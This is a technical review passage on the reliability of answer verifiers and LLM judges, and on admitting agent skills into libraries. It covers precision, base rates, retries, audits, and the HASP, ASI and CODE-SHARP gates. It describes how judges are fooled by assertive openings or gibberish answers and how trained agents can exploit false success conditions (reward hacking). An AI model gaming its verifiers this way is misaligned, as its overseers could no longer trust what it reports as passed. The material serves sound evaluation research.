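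Huang and colleagues found a much smaller difference between judges and programs. They collected answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and used GPT-4o's labels as the standard. The table shows results for one rule-based checker and four language models on MATH, a widely used dataset, and Skywork-OR1, a harder one. The last two models listed had extra training in checking answers.

| Verifier | Precision, MATH | Recall, MATH | Precision, Skywork-OR1 | Recall, Skywork-OR1 |
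|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules) | 99.9% | 95.1% | 98.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 95.4% | 97.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 99.1% | 78.0% | 94.8% | 72.1% |
| xVerify-3B | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 92.5% |
| general-verifier | 99.7% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 95.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the rules. The small DeepSeek model rejected far more correct answers, and Huang and colleagues suggest that small models sometimes overthink simple cases. The two specially trained models were almost as precise as the rules and recognised 3 to 8 percentage points more of the correct answers.

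These high precisions are compatible with the 33.6% false positive rate on MATH-500, because precision is a share of the accepted answers and the false positive rate is a share of the wrong ones. A judge can have high precision simply because it sees few wrong answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right ones and a third of the wrong ones. It accepts 855 right answers and about 33 wrong ones, so its precision is 96%.

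In another test, Huang and colleagues gave the language models only the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, most of which were wrong. The average precision of the general-purpose models fell to between 66% and 84%, and they recognised only 49–59% of the right answers. The trained general-verifier did better, with a precision of 90%, and recognised 86% of the right answers.

The right answers in this group are hard to verify with rules. For a question about an angle, the reference was π/4 and the response gave 45°. A small reasoning model handled this case by converting degrees to radians. Another question asked how many intersection points the diagonals of a polygon with *n* sides have. The reference used the standard symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 items from *n*, and the response expanded this to *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24.

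The study uses GPT-4o, which compares answers with references, as the standard for scoring verifiers. Any error that GPT-4o shares with the models under test counts as a correct verdict, which could inflate their scores relative to the rule-based verifiers. This risk is probably small, because GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of human annotators. But neither GPT-4o nor the annotators had to check whether the stored references were correct, so the results measure how well each verifier recognises a match, not how well it detects a wrong solution.

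### Models that explain and models that only classify

Generative model-based verifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while discriminative ones return only the verdict. In the table above, xVerify-3B is discriminative and the other three models are generative.

The difference is small on ordinary answers, but it was large when Huang and colleagues tried to fool the verifiers. They paired each of 471 problems with 13 kinds of worthless answer, such as a lone bracket, meaningless text, or an opening that asserts the answer is correct. The table shows how often each verifier accepted four of these kinds.

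| Verifier | Type | Assertive opening | Explanation in place of an answer | Empty symbol | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | generative | 30.2% | 61.6% | 29.7% | 9.8% |
| general-verifier | generative | 22.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | generative | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| xVerify-3B | discriminative | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On Skywork-OR1, general-verifier recognised more correct answers than xVerify-3B, with similar precision. A developer who compared the two only on ordinary answers might well have chosen general-verifier, which is easier to fool.

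Extra training can make a verifier more accurate but also easier to fool. Huang and colleagues trained their own verifier from the small DeepSeek model. On the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, the verifier's precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. But it also accepted 35.0% of the answers with an assertive opening, up from 21.7% before training.

Huang and colleagues argue that written reasoning gives a misleading answer more chances to affect the verdict. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The only discriminative verifiers they tested were two sizes of xVerify, which share a developer and a training method. Qwen2.5-72B, a large generative model, did about as well against the tricks in the table, so size and training may matter as much as the form of the output. Size alone doesn't explain the result, since a mathematics version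 of the same 72-billion-parameter model accepted 37.8% of the explanations.

A rule-based checker has little trouble rejecting an answer such as a lone bracket, because a bracket isn't equal to any number. A language-model judge that accepts such answers may matter little in a one-time filter on ordinary work, which rarely contains them, but a model trained against that judge can learn to exploit these false positives.

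### Why the results differ

The results are mostly consistent once we account for what each program reads. The OpenComputer checks read the state of an application, where a cell either contains a value or doesn't. The web rules often read a reply in ordinary language, and a correct reply can be worded in many ways. Mathematical answers also have many equivalent forms, but a good program can convert most of them, so rules miss far fewer correct answers in mathematics than on the web.

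The quality of the program matters as well as its kind. Before the repairs, the OpenComputer checks agreed with people roughly 85% of the time, about as often as the web benchmarks' rules agreed with experts. The tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence. But repairing the programs raised the OpenComputer figure to 94% on the same attempts and human labels. When a judge beats a set of rules, the rules may therefore have a fault that a few hours of debugging would fix.

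Better judges could also change the comparison, although so far those that make fewer errors of one kind seem to make more of the other. Among the AgentRewardBench judges, which used models from 2024 and early 2025, Qwen2.5-VL recognised the most successes but was less precise than GPT-4o. When Rosset and colleagues gave two older judge designs a newer model, the judges accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. On web tasks, judges had the advantage of recognising good work that the rules missed, and a stricter judge may lose much of that advantage.

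## From error rates to the quality of what is accepted

The same gate can produce a clean library from one batch of candidates and a poor one from another, because precision depends on the base rate as well as on the gate's errors. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate. Good candidates that pass make up *bR* of the batch, and bad candidates that pass make up (1 − *b*)*F*, so

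precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

If 300 of 1,000 web trajectories are good, the official rules, with 55.9% recall and 83.8% precision, accept about 200 trajectories, of which 32 are bad. The GPT-4o judge accepts about 357, of which 108 are bad. The 30% base rate is illustrative, but Lù and colleagues measured the precision and recall of both on AgentRewardBench. Dividing by the 700 bad trajectories gives false positive rates of about 4.6% for the rules and 15.4% for the judge.

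The next table keeps recall and these false positive rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

| Base rate | Precision of the rules | Precision of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | 89% |
| 30% | 84% | 70% |
| 10% | 57% | 37% |
| 1% | 11% | 5% |

When only 10% of candidates are good, most of what the judge accepts is bad, even though it still rejects about 85% of bad work. A developer who moves a gate from easy tasks to hard ones should expect a similar drop in the quality of accepted work, even if the gate's error rates stay the same.

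Odds make the relationship simpler. The odds that an accepted candidate is good are

*b* / (1 − *b*) × *R* / *F*.

The ratio *R*/*F* is about 12 for the rules and 5.4 for the judge. To reach 90% precision at a base rate of 10%, a gate needs a ratio of 81. At its current recall, the judge would reach that ratio only if its false positive rate fell from 15.4% to about 1%.

### When the error rates change too

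Error rates usually change when the candidates do. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that checks answers without a stored reference. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that the checker rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

Something similar happens with unit tests. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. But *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found on the same benchmark that programs that pass the tests are wrong more often when a weaker model wrote them.

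The two findings are compatible because the first is about the false positive rate and the second is about precision. If GPT-4o is right 90% of the time, Vicuna is right 10% of the time and the tests accept every correct program, precision is 97% for GPT-4o and 88% for Vicuna. GPT-4o's mistakes are harder to catch, but it makes so few that a larger share of its accepted programs are correct.

### Trying again until something passes

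Many systems let an agent repeat a task until the gate accepts an attempt. Suppose each attempt at a task is good with probability *p*, independently of the others. The gate accepts an attempt with probability

*s* = *pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*,

and Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a good accepted attempt within *N* tries is

(*pR* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the precision formula with *p* as the base rate. It doesn't contain *N*, so more tries raise the chance that something passes without raising the chance that what passes is good.

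For a task the agent can't do, *p* is zero and anything that passes is a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive in five independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *F*)⁵, which is about 21% for the rules and 57% for the judge.

Retrying also lowers the precision of the whole collection, because it gives the gate more chances to accept a bad attempt on the hardest tasks. The example below has 100 tasks that the agent does correctly 60% of the time and 100 that it can never do, so 30% of first attempts are good. The agent stops retrying a task as soon as the gate accepts an attempt.

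| Attempts allowed | Rules: good / bad accepted | Precision | Judge: good / bad accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 / 6 | 83.8% | 50 / 22 | 69.8% |
| 5 | 84 / 26 | 76.6% | 88 / 68 | 56.5% |
| Unlimited | 95 / 105 | 47.4% | 89 / 111 | 44.5% |

The rules' low recall matters much less when the agent can try again. With five attempts, they accept almost as many good results as the judge does and fewer than half as many bad ones.

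Stroebl and colleagues saw this pattern in real programs. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts, sharply for Llama 3.1 70B and more gradually for Code Llama. The easy tasks were solved early, leaving the hard ones for later attempts. For several weaker models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a similar rise for mathematics, based on human experts' rechecks of accepted solutions.

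### When the errors are correlated

The figures of 21% and 57% assume that the gate's errors on the five attempts are independent. If the agent repeats the same trick and the gate accepts it every time, the extra attempts add no risk. The chance of a false acceptance, averaged over tasks, would stay at 4.6% or 15.4%, but the errors would be concentrated in a few tasks where the gate always accepts bad work.

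Real checkers fall in between. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) examined 24,998 mathematics problems with eight answers each from a small Qwen model. The correlation between the checker's errors on answers to the same problem was 0.53. By the effective-votes formula used earlier for panels of judges, eight verdicts therefore carried about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems, which Xin did not separate out.

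By a rough calculation, if the web gates had the same correlation and their false positive rates varied between tasks according to a beta distribution (a standard model for varying rates), the chance of accepting at least one of five bad attempts would be about 10% for the rules and 30% for the judge.

Correlation also makes retries less useful for recovering good work. For example, an agent that always answers in a full sentence will fail an exact-match rule on every attempt.

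Asking more judges about each attempt does not always help either. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Going from one verdict to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, so the ratio *R*/*F* fell from 1.84 to 1.79. The extra judging was worthwhile on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%.

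### How far a stricter threshold can go

If a gate returns a score, a developer can make it stricter by raising the threshold for passing, but it then takes more attempts to get one that passes. If each attempt passes with probability *s*, the expected number of attempts is 1/*s*. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens as the developer keeps raising the threshold. It uses the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold.

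At very strict thresholds, both rates approach zero on most such curves, and precision then depends on how quickly recall rises as the curve leaves the origin. If the slope there is *m*, precision on a task approaches

*mp* / (*mp* + 1 − *p*).

With *p* at 10%, a slope of 10 limits precision to about 53%, no matter how many attempts the developer generates. Precision can reach 100% only if some threshold rejects every bad attempt and still accepts some good ones, or if the curve is vertical at the origin.

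This limit is hard to predict from a small test. Testing at a lenient threshold measures the opposite end of the curve, and Dorner and colleagues prove that two judges can perform identically with few attempts and very differently with many. A developer who plans to accept only the top 1% of candidates therefore needs labels for candidates that score in that range.

### Which error costs more

A false negative usually wastes only one candidate, but false negatives are more serious if the gate keeps rejecting the same kind of work. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker without references that rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter.

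False negatives also matter when there is no second attempt. Iyengar examined an agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one try each. Discarding patches that a judge scored below 0.5 lowered this rate to 25.1%. The filter could only lower the rate, because a wrong patch counted the same as no patch. With four or more tries per issue, a strict threshold became useful.

If an agent uses a faulty skill in 20 tasks before anyone notices, one false positive can cause 20 failures. The problem may also grow as a collection matures. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical work on AI discovery, shows that if the false positive rate stays fixed, invalid results can enter a collection faster than new genuine ones and then influence what the model generates next. Genuinely new results become rarer, which lowers the base rate in the precision formula.

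A simple rule turns these costs into a threshold. Let *C*ₚ be the cost of accepting a bad candidate, *C*ₙ the cost of rejecting a good one, and *q* the probability that a candidate with a given score is good. Accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*C*ₚ and rejecting it has an expected cost of *qC*ₙ. Accepting is cheaper if

*q* > *C*ₚ / (*C*ₚ + *C*ₙ).

If accepting a bad skill does four times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the gate should accept only candidates that are at least 80% likely to be good. The developer has to estimate that likelihood from labelled examples, because a judge's score of 8 out of 10 is not an 80% probability. If 85% of the labelled candidates that scored 8 were good and 70% of those that scored 7 were, the threshold should be 8.

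A gate that only accepts or rejects assigns the same *q* to everything it accepts, equal to its precision. At a base rate of 30%, only the rules pass the 80% test. At 10%, both the rules and the judge fail, and by this measure the developer would do better to store nothing until the gate or the agent improves.

A developer can use the same rule to decide when to stop retrying. Stroebl and colleagues model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval by assuming that 58% of tasks are easy and 42% are hard, and that the model solves easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Under these assumptions, 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, two attempts are worthwhile.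 If it does four times as much harm, the agent should stop after one. In their experiments with real programs, the best number of attempts at that ratio of harm to benefit was at most five for each of four models, even if computing was free.

### Estimating the rates from a small audit

All of these calculations require *R* and *F*, which a developer can estimate by having people label a random sample of both accepted and rejected candidates. Labeling only the accepted candidates in the library gives the precision, but not the recall or the false positive rate, because those also depend on how many good and bad candidates the gate rejected.

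Say the judge has accepted 357 of 1,000 candidates, and people label 100 of the accepted ones and 100 of the rejected ones. They find 70 good candidates in the first group and 8 in the second. Each group has to be scaled up to its real size:

- Good candidates accepted: 0.70 × 357 ≈ 250
- Good candidates rejected: 0.08 × 643 ≈ 51
- Bad candidates accepted: 0.30 × 357 ≈ 107
- Bad candidates rejected: 0.92 × 643 ≈ 592

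Recall is then 250 / 301, or 83%, and the false positive rate is 107 / 699, or 15%. Pooling the 200 labels without scaling would give 90% and 25%, because the sample overrepresents accepted candidates.

The estimate of recall depends heavily on the eight good candidates among the rejected ones. The 95% interval for that 8% runs from about 4% to 15%, which alone would put recall between 72% and 90%. Labellers should also work without seeing the gate's verdict, since it can influence their answers.

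*Catching One in Five* (2026) illustrates why audits need to sample both what a judge flags and what it passes. It describes a judge that looks for defects in conversations with transaction agents. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so an audit of only the flagged conversations would have missed them all.

### Correcting an observed acceptance rate

Once a developer knows a gate's error rates, the share of candidates it accepts in a new batch can be used to estimate how many are good. The acceptance rate is *a* = *bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*. Solving for *b* gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978:

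*b* = (*a* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

For example, a judge accepted 83 of 100 candidates known to be good and 15 of 100 known to be bad. It then accepted 220 of 1,000 new ones. The estimated base rate of good candidates is (0.22 − 0.15) / (0.83 − 0.15), or about 10%, which is less than half the acceptance rate. The precision formula then gives about 39%.

This estimate is very uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance, with *n* new candidates, *m*₁ labelled good ones and *m*₀ labelled bad ones:

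[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + (1 − *b*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *b*²*R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* − *F*)².

In the example, the 95% interval for the base rate runs from about 0% to 20%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. The estimated base rate would be 3% if the false positive rate were 20%, and 16% if it were 10%. Labeling more bad candidates would therefore reduce the uncertainty most. Lee and colleagues derive a rule that would split the same 200 labels into about 154 for bad candidates and 46 for good ones, which would narrow the interval to about 2–19%.

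Labelling 200 of the new candidates directly would do better, with an interval of about 6–14%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found them all too inaccurate for the correction to beat direct labelling with the same number of labels. To beat it, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad items needs to be right at least 85% of the time, even at the most favourable base rate, 50%. The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist and new batches keep arriving. It remains valid when the base rate changes, as long as *R* and *F* don't, whereas a precision figure from an old batch does not.

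Correcting with error rates estimated from too few labels can produce impossible values. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one of the two error rates rested on only three labels, and three of four corrected values fell below zero. The formula is more dependable with a good classifier and enough labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The classifier recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs in the labelled set and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94.

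The formula also becomes unstable as *R* − *F* approaches zero, because it divides by that difference. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing one set of error rates for different models can make the estimates worse. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, *R* − *F* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In one comparison on these questions, correcting with shared error rates gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate model. A developer who compares two agents, or replaces one with a newer version, should therefore label a fresh sample from each.

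## Admitting executable skills to a library

Most of the error rates reported so far are for a gate's verdict on a single attempt. But the agent will run a program from its skill library again in different circumstances, and a program that succeeded once because the agent happened to be holding the right tool can fail the next time. The gate therefore has to check both that the attempt succeeded and that the program is likely to work again.

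### One successful run in Voyager

*Voyager* is an early example of generating, checking and storing skills automatically. GPT-4 proposes a task in Minecraft and writes a JavaScript program for it, and the game runs the program. A separate GPT-4 call judges whether the agent has completed the task. If it has, the agent stores the program in the library with a short description that it can search later. If not, the agent rewrites the program using the judge's feedback on what is missing. After four failed versions, the agent moves on to another task.

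The prompt that Wang and colleagues published for this judge includes the task, general advice about it, and the agent's state after the attempt, including its inventory, health, hunger and nearby blocks. It omits the program and the state before the attempt. In the prompt's worked examples, the judge infers from rotten flesh in the inventory that the agent killed a zombie, and from a full hunger bar that it ate. Both inferences can produce false positives. An agent that still carries rotten flesh from an earlier fight could pass a second zombie task without fighting, and one that was never hungry could pass any eating task without eating.

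The limits of the judge's evidence also affect which skills the agent tries to learn. The prompt for proposing tasks excludes tasks that the player's status can't confirm, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given size. It rules out all building, planting and trading tasks.

A successful run can also leave faulty code untested. Wang and colleagues print an example of a stored skill that crafts wooden planks. It checks the inventory for a log and records the wood type. If there is no log, it mines one but doesn't update the record, so the wood type is still undefined when it tries to craft the planks, and the call fails. If the agent started with a log, this branch would never run, and the judge would accept the skill after seeing the new planks. Another stored skill, which mines ten blocks of deepslate, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one, although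 the instructions for writing code call for such checks.

When Wang and colleagues removed the judge, the number of different items the agent discovered fell by 73%. This was the largest drop for any of the three types of feedback they tested, but it doesn't measure the value of filtering alone, because the judge also produced the criticism that guided each rewrite, and its verdict determined when the agent stopped rewriting. Without the judge, the agent wrote four versions of the program for every task, even if the first one had worked. If the test had the same limit of 160 rounds as the main experiments, the agent could have attempted at most 40 tasks. No version of the experiment replaced the judge with a programmatic check, so the result can't show which of the two works better.

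The accepted skills were still useful. Wang and colleagues gave the agent four new tasks in a fresh world, with three attempts at each. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average depending on the task. Without the library, it failed one attempt and needed 26 to 36 rounds for the others. A library can help this much even if some of its programs are faulty, because the agent receives the error message when a skill fails and can write new code to avoid the problem.

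### Running the skill again

Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a method for web agents, runs each new skill before storing it. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, give the example of a shop owner who wants to know how many reviews contain the word "satisfied". The process has six steps:

1. The agent attempts the task with basic actions, such as clicking and typing. If a judge rejects the attempt, the process ends here.
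2. A model turns parts of the attempt into short functions. In this case, one function opens the page of reviews and another searches it for a term.
3. The model rewrites the attempt, replacing basic actions with calls to the new functions.
4. ASI removes any basic actions after the last of these calls. Here, this deletes the closing message, which gave the user the answer, 2.
5. ASI runs the shortened attempt on the website, and the agent completes the task from there.
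6. The functions enter the library if the judge considers the new attempt successful, the attempt used at least one new function, and every call to one changed the page. ASI stores only the functions that the attempt called.

The fourth step keeps the test from being circular by removing the old message, which would show the right answer even if both functions had failed.

A program can check whether the attempt called a function and whether the page changed, but the judge decides whether the task succeeded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet acts as the agent, writes the skills and judges the results, so self-preference could make its judgments more lenient.

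The second run uses the same task as the first, so it can miss some faulty functions. A search function with the word "satisfied" fixed in its code would pass because the test searches for that word. Testing the function on a second search term would reveal the problem. A useless function could also pass. If it opened the wrong menu, the page would change, and the agent could then go back and complete the task with basic actions. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the agent's performance with and without the function.

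Wang and colleagues compared ASI with Agent Workflow Memory, an earlier method that stores skills as text without testing them. ASI's programs passed its tests on 15.6% of turns, while Agent Workflow Memory added skills on 31.4%. ASI was more selective, but these figures don't show that the skills it rejected were bad. Some may have failed because the agent made an unrelated mistake on the second run.

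On the 812 tasks of WebArena, the agent succeeded 40.4% of the time with ASI, 36.3% with text skills and 32.7% with no skills. WebArena's own rules determined these scores, so the judge's leniency could not inflate them directly. The paper's headline gains of 23.5% over no skills and 11.3% over text skills are relative. The absolute gains are 7.7 and 4.1 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues tested four combinations on WebArena's shopping site to find out where the gain came from. In the first three, the agent could read the skills but not call them.

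| Form of the skills | Tested by running them | How the agent used them | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | No | Read | 32.6% |
| Programs | Yes | Read | 36.4% |
| Programs rewritten as text | Yes | Read | 39.0% |
| Programs | Yes | Called | 40.1% |

The first two rows differ in both the form of the skills and whether they were tested. The first and third rows are a better comparison because both use text, and the gain between them is 6.4 points. But the tested text came from short, single-purpose functions, while the untested text often mixed several tasks, such as finding a product and adding it to a wish list. Some of the gain may therefore come from dividing the skills better. Separating that effect from the effect of testing would require a row for untested programs.

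The baseline of 32.6% is also questionable, because in the main results that is the shopping score with no skills, while text skills scored 34.8%. Using 34.8% as the baseline would shrink the gain from 6.4 points to 4.2. The shopping site has 187 tasks, so the scores in the table correspond to 61, 68, 73 and 75 successes, and chance could account for much of the difference between neighbouring rows. Testing probably helped, but the experiment can't establish by how much.

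### A program, a judge, both or neither

*Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of gates for executable skills. In its system, HASP, a skill is a small program that runs at each step and can change what the agent does next. Each skill has one function that determines whether to intervene and another that returns the change. For example, if the agent is about to answer a question without reading any documents, a skill can make it read one first.

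HASP has two gates. The execution gate checks that the code is valid, defines both functions correctly and returns the right type of result. It runs the code in nine mock situations, which combine three invented states with three possible actions. The other gate is a review by a teacher model, GPT-4o, which reads the skill and scores five qualities from 0 to 1. The overall score is

*Q* = 0.25*c* + 0.20*t* + 0.20*i* + 0.20*e* + 0.15*v*,

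where *c* is the quality of the concept, *t* the trigger, *i* the intervention, *e* whether the code will run, and *v* how useful the skill is likely to be on new questions. A skill needs at least 0.60 if it refines an existing category and 0.75 if it opens a new one.

The execution gate doesn't test whether a skill helps. A program that turned every final answer into another search could pass all nine runs. The review score includes usefulness, but it also includes whether the code runs, which the gate has already checked. If *e* is 1, a skill that scores only 0.5 on the other four qualities still reaches 0.60.

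Liu and colleagues tested both gates while training a small Qwen model to answer questions that require several searches. The table shows accuracy on 200 questions from each of three datasets.

| Skills added during training | HotpotQA | 2Wiki | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that pass both gates | 69.0% | 74.0% | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| None (the original library stays fixed) | 69.5% | 72.5% | 36.0% | 59.3% |
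| Those that pass the execution gate | 61.0% | 61.0% | 24.5% | 48.8% |
| Those that pass the teacher's review | 59.0% | 57.0% | 25.5% | 47.2% |
| All candidates | 35.5% | 58.0% | 15.5% | 36.3% |

Adding skills that passed both gates raised accuracy by only one point over adding none. That is six questions out of 600, and less than the 1.5-point standard deviation that Liu and colleagues estimate between repeated runs. With either gate alone, accuracy fell by more than 10 points, and with neither it fell by 23. These figures suggest that a developer who can't vet new skills properly would do better not to add any.

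Compared with no filtering, the execution gate alone adds 12.5 points and the teacher's review alone adds 10.9. The 1.6-point difference is too small to say which is better. Using both adds 24.0 points, about the sum of the two gains, so they seem to catch different faults. This makes sense, because a model that reads code can miss an error that would appear when the code runs, and mock runs can't reveal a bad idea.

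### Problems with the HASP comparison

These results are in doubt because the paper's appendices conflict on how skills were admitted. One describes both gates as active in the runs behind the table. Another states that this training setup, called E5, made no calls to the teacher and only removed duplicates and code that didn't compile. A third describes an "audit-only" policy, under which every skill that compiled entered the library and the review score was only recorded. If either of the last two accounts is right for these runs, the best result in the table did not depend on the teacher's review.

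The recorded scores raise the same doubt. All 18 web-search skills in the records scored at least 0.745, so a threshold of 0.60 would have rejected none of them. A review that rejects nothing can't explain the table's 11.5-point improvement over the execution gate alone. Liu and colleagues may have used different candidates for the table, but these records don't support crediting the review with the improvement.

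Each row also comes from a single training run. The 1.5-point estimate covers repeated runs with the same seed and may not include variation from generating a different set of skills. One harmful skill that intervened on most questions could lower all of a row's scores. The results suggest that a badly filtered library can do a lot of damage, but they are weak evidence for the value of each gate.

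Liu and colleagues also report how using each group of related skills changed accuracy. The next table compares those changes with the teacher's average score for each group.

| Mistake the skills address | Review score | Change in exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Giving an unsupported answer | 0.89 | +13.3 points |
| Answering too early | 0.88 | +11.1 points |
| Answering without reading a document | 0.84 | +0.4 points |
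| Harmful intervention by another skill | 0.84 | −0.8 points |
| Focusing on the wrong person or thing | 0.80 | +6.7 points |

The two most useful groups received the highest review scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, but the third most useful received the lowest, below two groups that had almost no effect. The individual results move in steps of about 1.7 points, which suggests that the test had only 60 questions, so the small changes mean little. Even so, a difference of 0.05 in the review score would be a poor reason to choose one skill over another.

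Neither gate requires a skill to improve the agent's answers before admitting it. The change in accuracy would be a more relevant gate. HASP calculates this change for new skills, but uses it as part of the reward for training the model that writes them.

### Testing whether an agent can learn a skill

*CODE-SHARP* does require a measured improvement. Its skills are unusual in that each is a program that sets a goal for an agent in training and rewards the agent for reaching it, rather than controlling the agent directly. The program contains a success condition and a list of requirements, each linked to an existing skill. For a stone pickaxe, success might mean having at least one in the inventory. If the agent has no stone, the program directs it to the skill for mining stone, which may in turn direct it to the skill for making a wooden pickaxe.

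*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) uses a judge and then a training test. A language model proposes several skills, and the judge selects up to two that seem correctly written, learnable and different from those already stored. A copy of the agent then trains with the new skills added. A skill enters the library if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least 5 percentage points between the first and last evaluations.

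This test rejects some skills that a successful run would let through. A trivial skill fails because if the agent already succeeds 98% of the time, the rate can't rise by five points. A skill that is far too hard also fails, because its rate stays at zero. But the threshold could admit some skills by chance. If the true success rate stays at 10% and each evaluation consists of 100 attempts, the measured rate would still rise by five points or more roughly one time in eight.

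A larger problem is that the candidate skill supplies its own success condition. Suppose a skill for defeating a zombie checks only that a zombie was nearby a moment ago and is now gone. The agent can meet this condition by walking away, which is easier to learn than fighting, so the success rate rises and the skill passes. The agent is rewarded for this false positive, so more training would only make it better at walking away.

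Only the judge could reject such a condition, since it reads the code before training begins. But the correctness criterion that Bornemann and colleagues describe covers the program's format and its links to earlier skills, and doesn't explicitly include whether the success condition matches the skill's name. A developer could add that check to the judge's instructions, or write a few test states by hand, including one in which the zombie is alive but out of view.

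Independent tests suggest that many of the success conditions were sound. Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game, has 22 achievements defined by people, such as making an iron sword. Bornemann and colleagues removed all references to these achievements from the material they gave the language model. The trained agent had a median success rate of 94.8% across the achievements, compared with 15.8% for OMNI, an earlier method in which a language model also proposes tasks. An agent that had learned mainly to satisfy false conditions would probably not do this well.

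The test covers only part of the library, because Bornemann and colleagues used the stored skill with the most similar name for each achievement. A false condition in any other skill could go unnoticed. The comparison with OMNI is between two complete systems that represent skills differently, so it doesn't show how much the judge or the training test contributed.

### Repairing skills after admission

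*CODE-SHARP* continues to revise skills after they enter the library. A language model proposes changes to a skill's requirements or to the earlier skills it relies on, and the agent tries each version without further training. A new version replaces the old one only if it has a higher success rate. In a long run on a larger version of the game, this process raised the average success rate of about 20 skills from 24.3% to 41.0%. One original skill sent the agent down to a dungeon to fight an orc before it had made a stone sword, and the revised skill had it make the sword first.

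These repairs can correct how the agent reaches a goal, but they are unlikely to correct a skill whose success condition is false. The system chooses skills for revision with a probability proportional to one minus their success rate. A skill with a false success condition that the agent meets 95% of the time has a weight of 0.05, while a sound but difficult skill with a success rate of 20% has a weight of 0.80, so the system is 16 times as likely to revise the sound one. A revision also changes only the skill's requirements and links, not its success condition.

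When HASP accepts a refinement of an existing skill, the agent runs the new version instead of the old one. A false positive can therefore both add a bad program and displace a good one. Requiring the new version to beat the old one on the same questions would reduce this risk. HASP keeps old versions on disk, so a developer could also restore one.

Some skills work when they are admitted to the library but fail later. In a test of whether ASI's skills transferred to other websites, a function for sorting products worked on the original shop, which used a drop-down menu, but not on Target's website, where sorting opens a sidebar. The agents often recognised this and avoided the function. A stricter admission test could have caught the problem only if it had included Target's website.

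### When later use can remove bad skills

If a system removes skills that perform poorly, it can tolerate more mistakes at admission. *FlowEvo* (2026) tested this by flipping 20% of the admission labels between accept and reject. Performance fell by only 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The drop was probably small because the system removed bad skills after they performed poorly in use. The result doesn't rule out a small loss, but 1.7 points is far less than the 23 points that HASP lost without filtering. The two systems differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to later removal.

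The removal step has more to discard when fewer of the candidates are good. If a gate mislabels 20% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones, 73% of the skills it admits are good when 40 of 100 candidates are good, but only 31% are when 10 of 100 are. In the second case, the removal step has to find and discard most of the library.

Random flips are also easier to recover from than the errors that real gates make. If the same gate admits a skill and monitors its later use, it may repeat its mistake. A check that compares inventories will accept iron from a chest every time, so the skill's record will look perfect as long as the chest has iron. Suppose each use of a bad skill has a probability *d* of causing a failure that the system detects. The chance that the skill survives *n* uses is

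(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If a monitor has probability *d* of catching a bad skill on each use, about 3% of bad skills survive five uses when *d* is 0.5, and about 77% survive when *d* is 0.05. If the monitor can't detect the fault, all of them survive.

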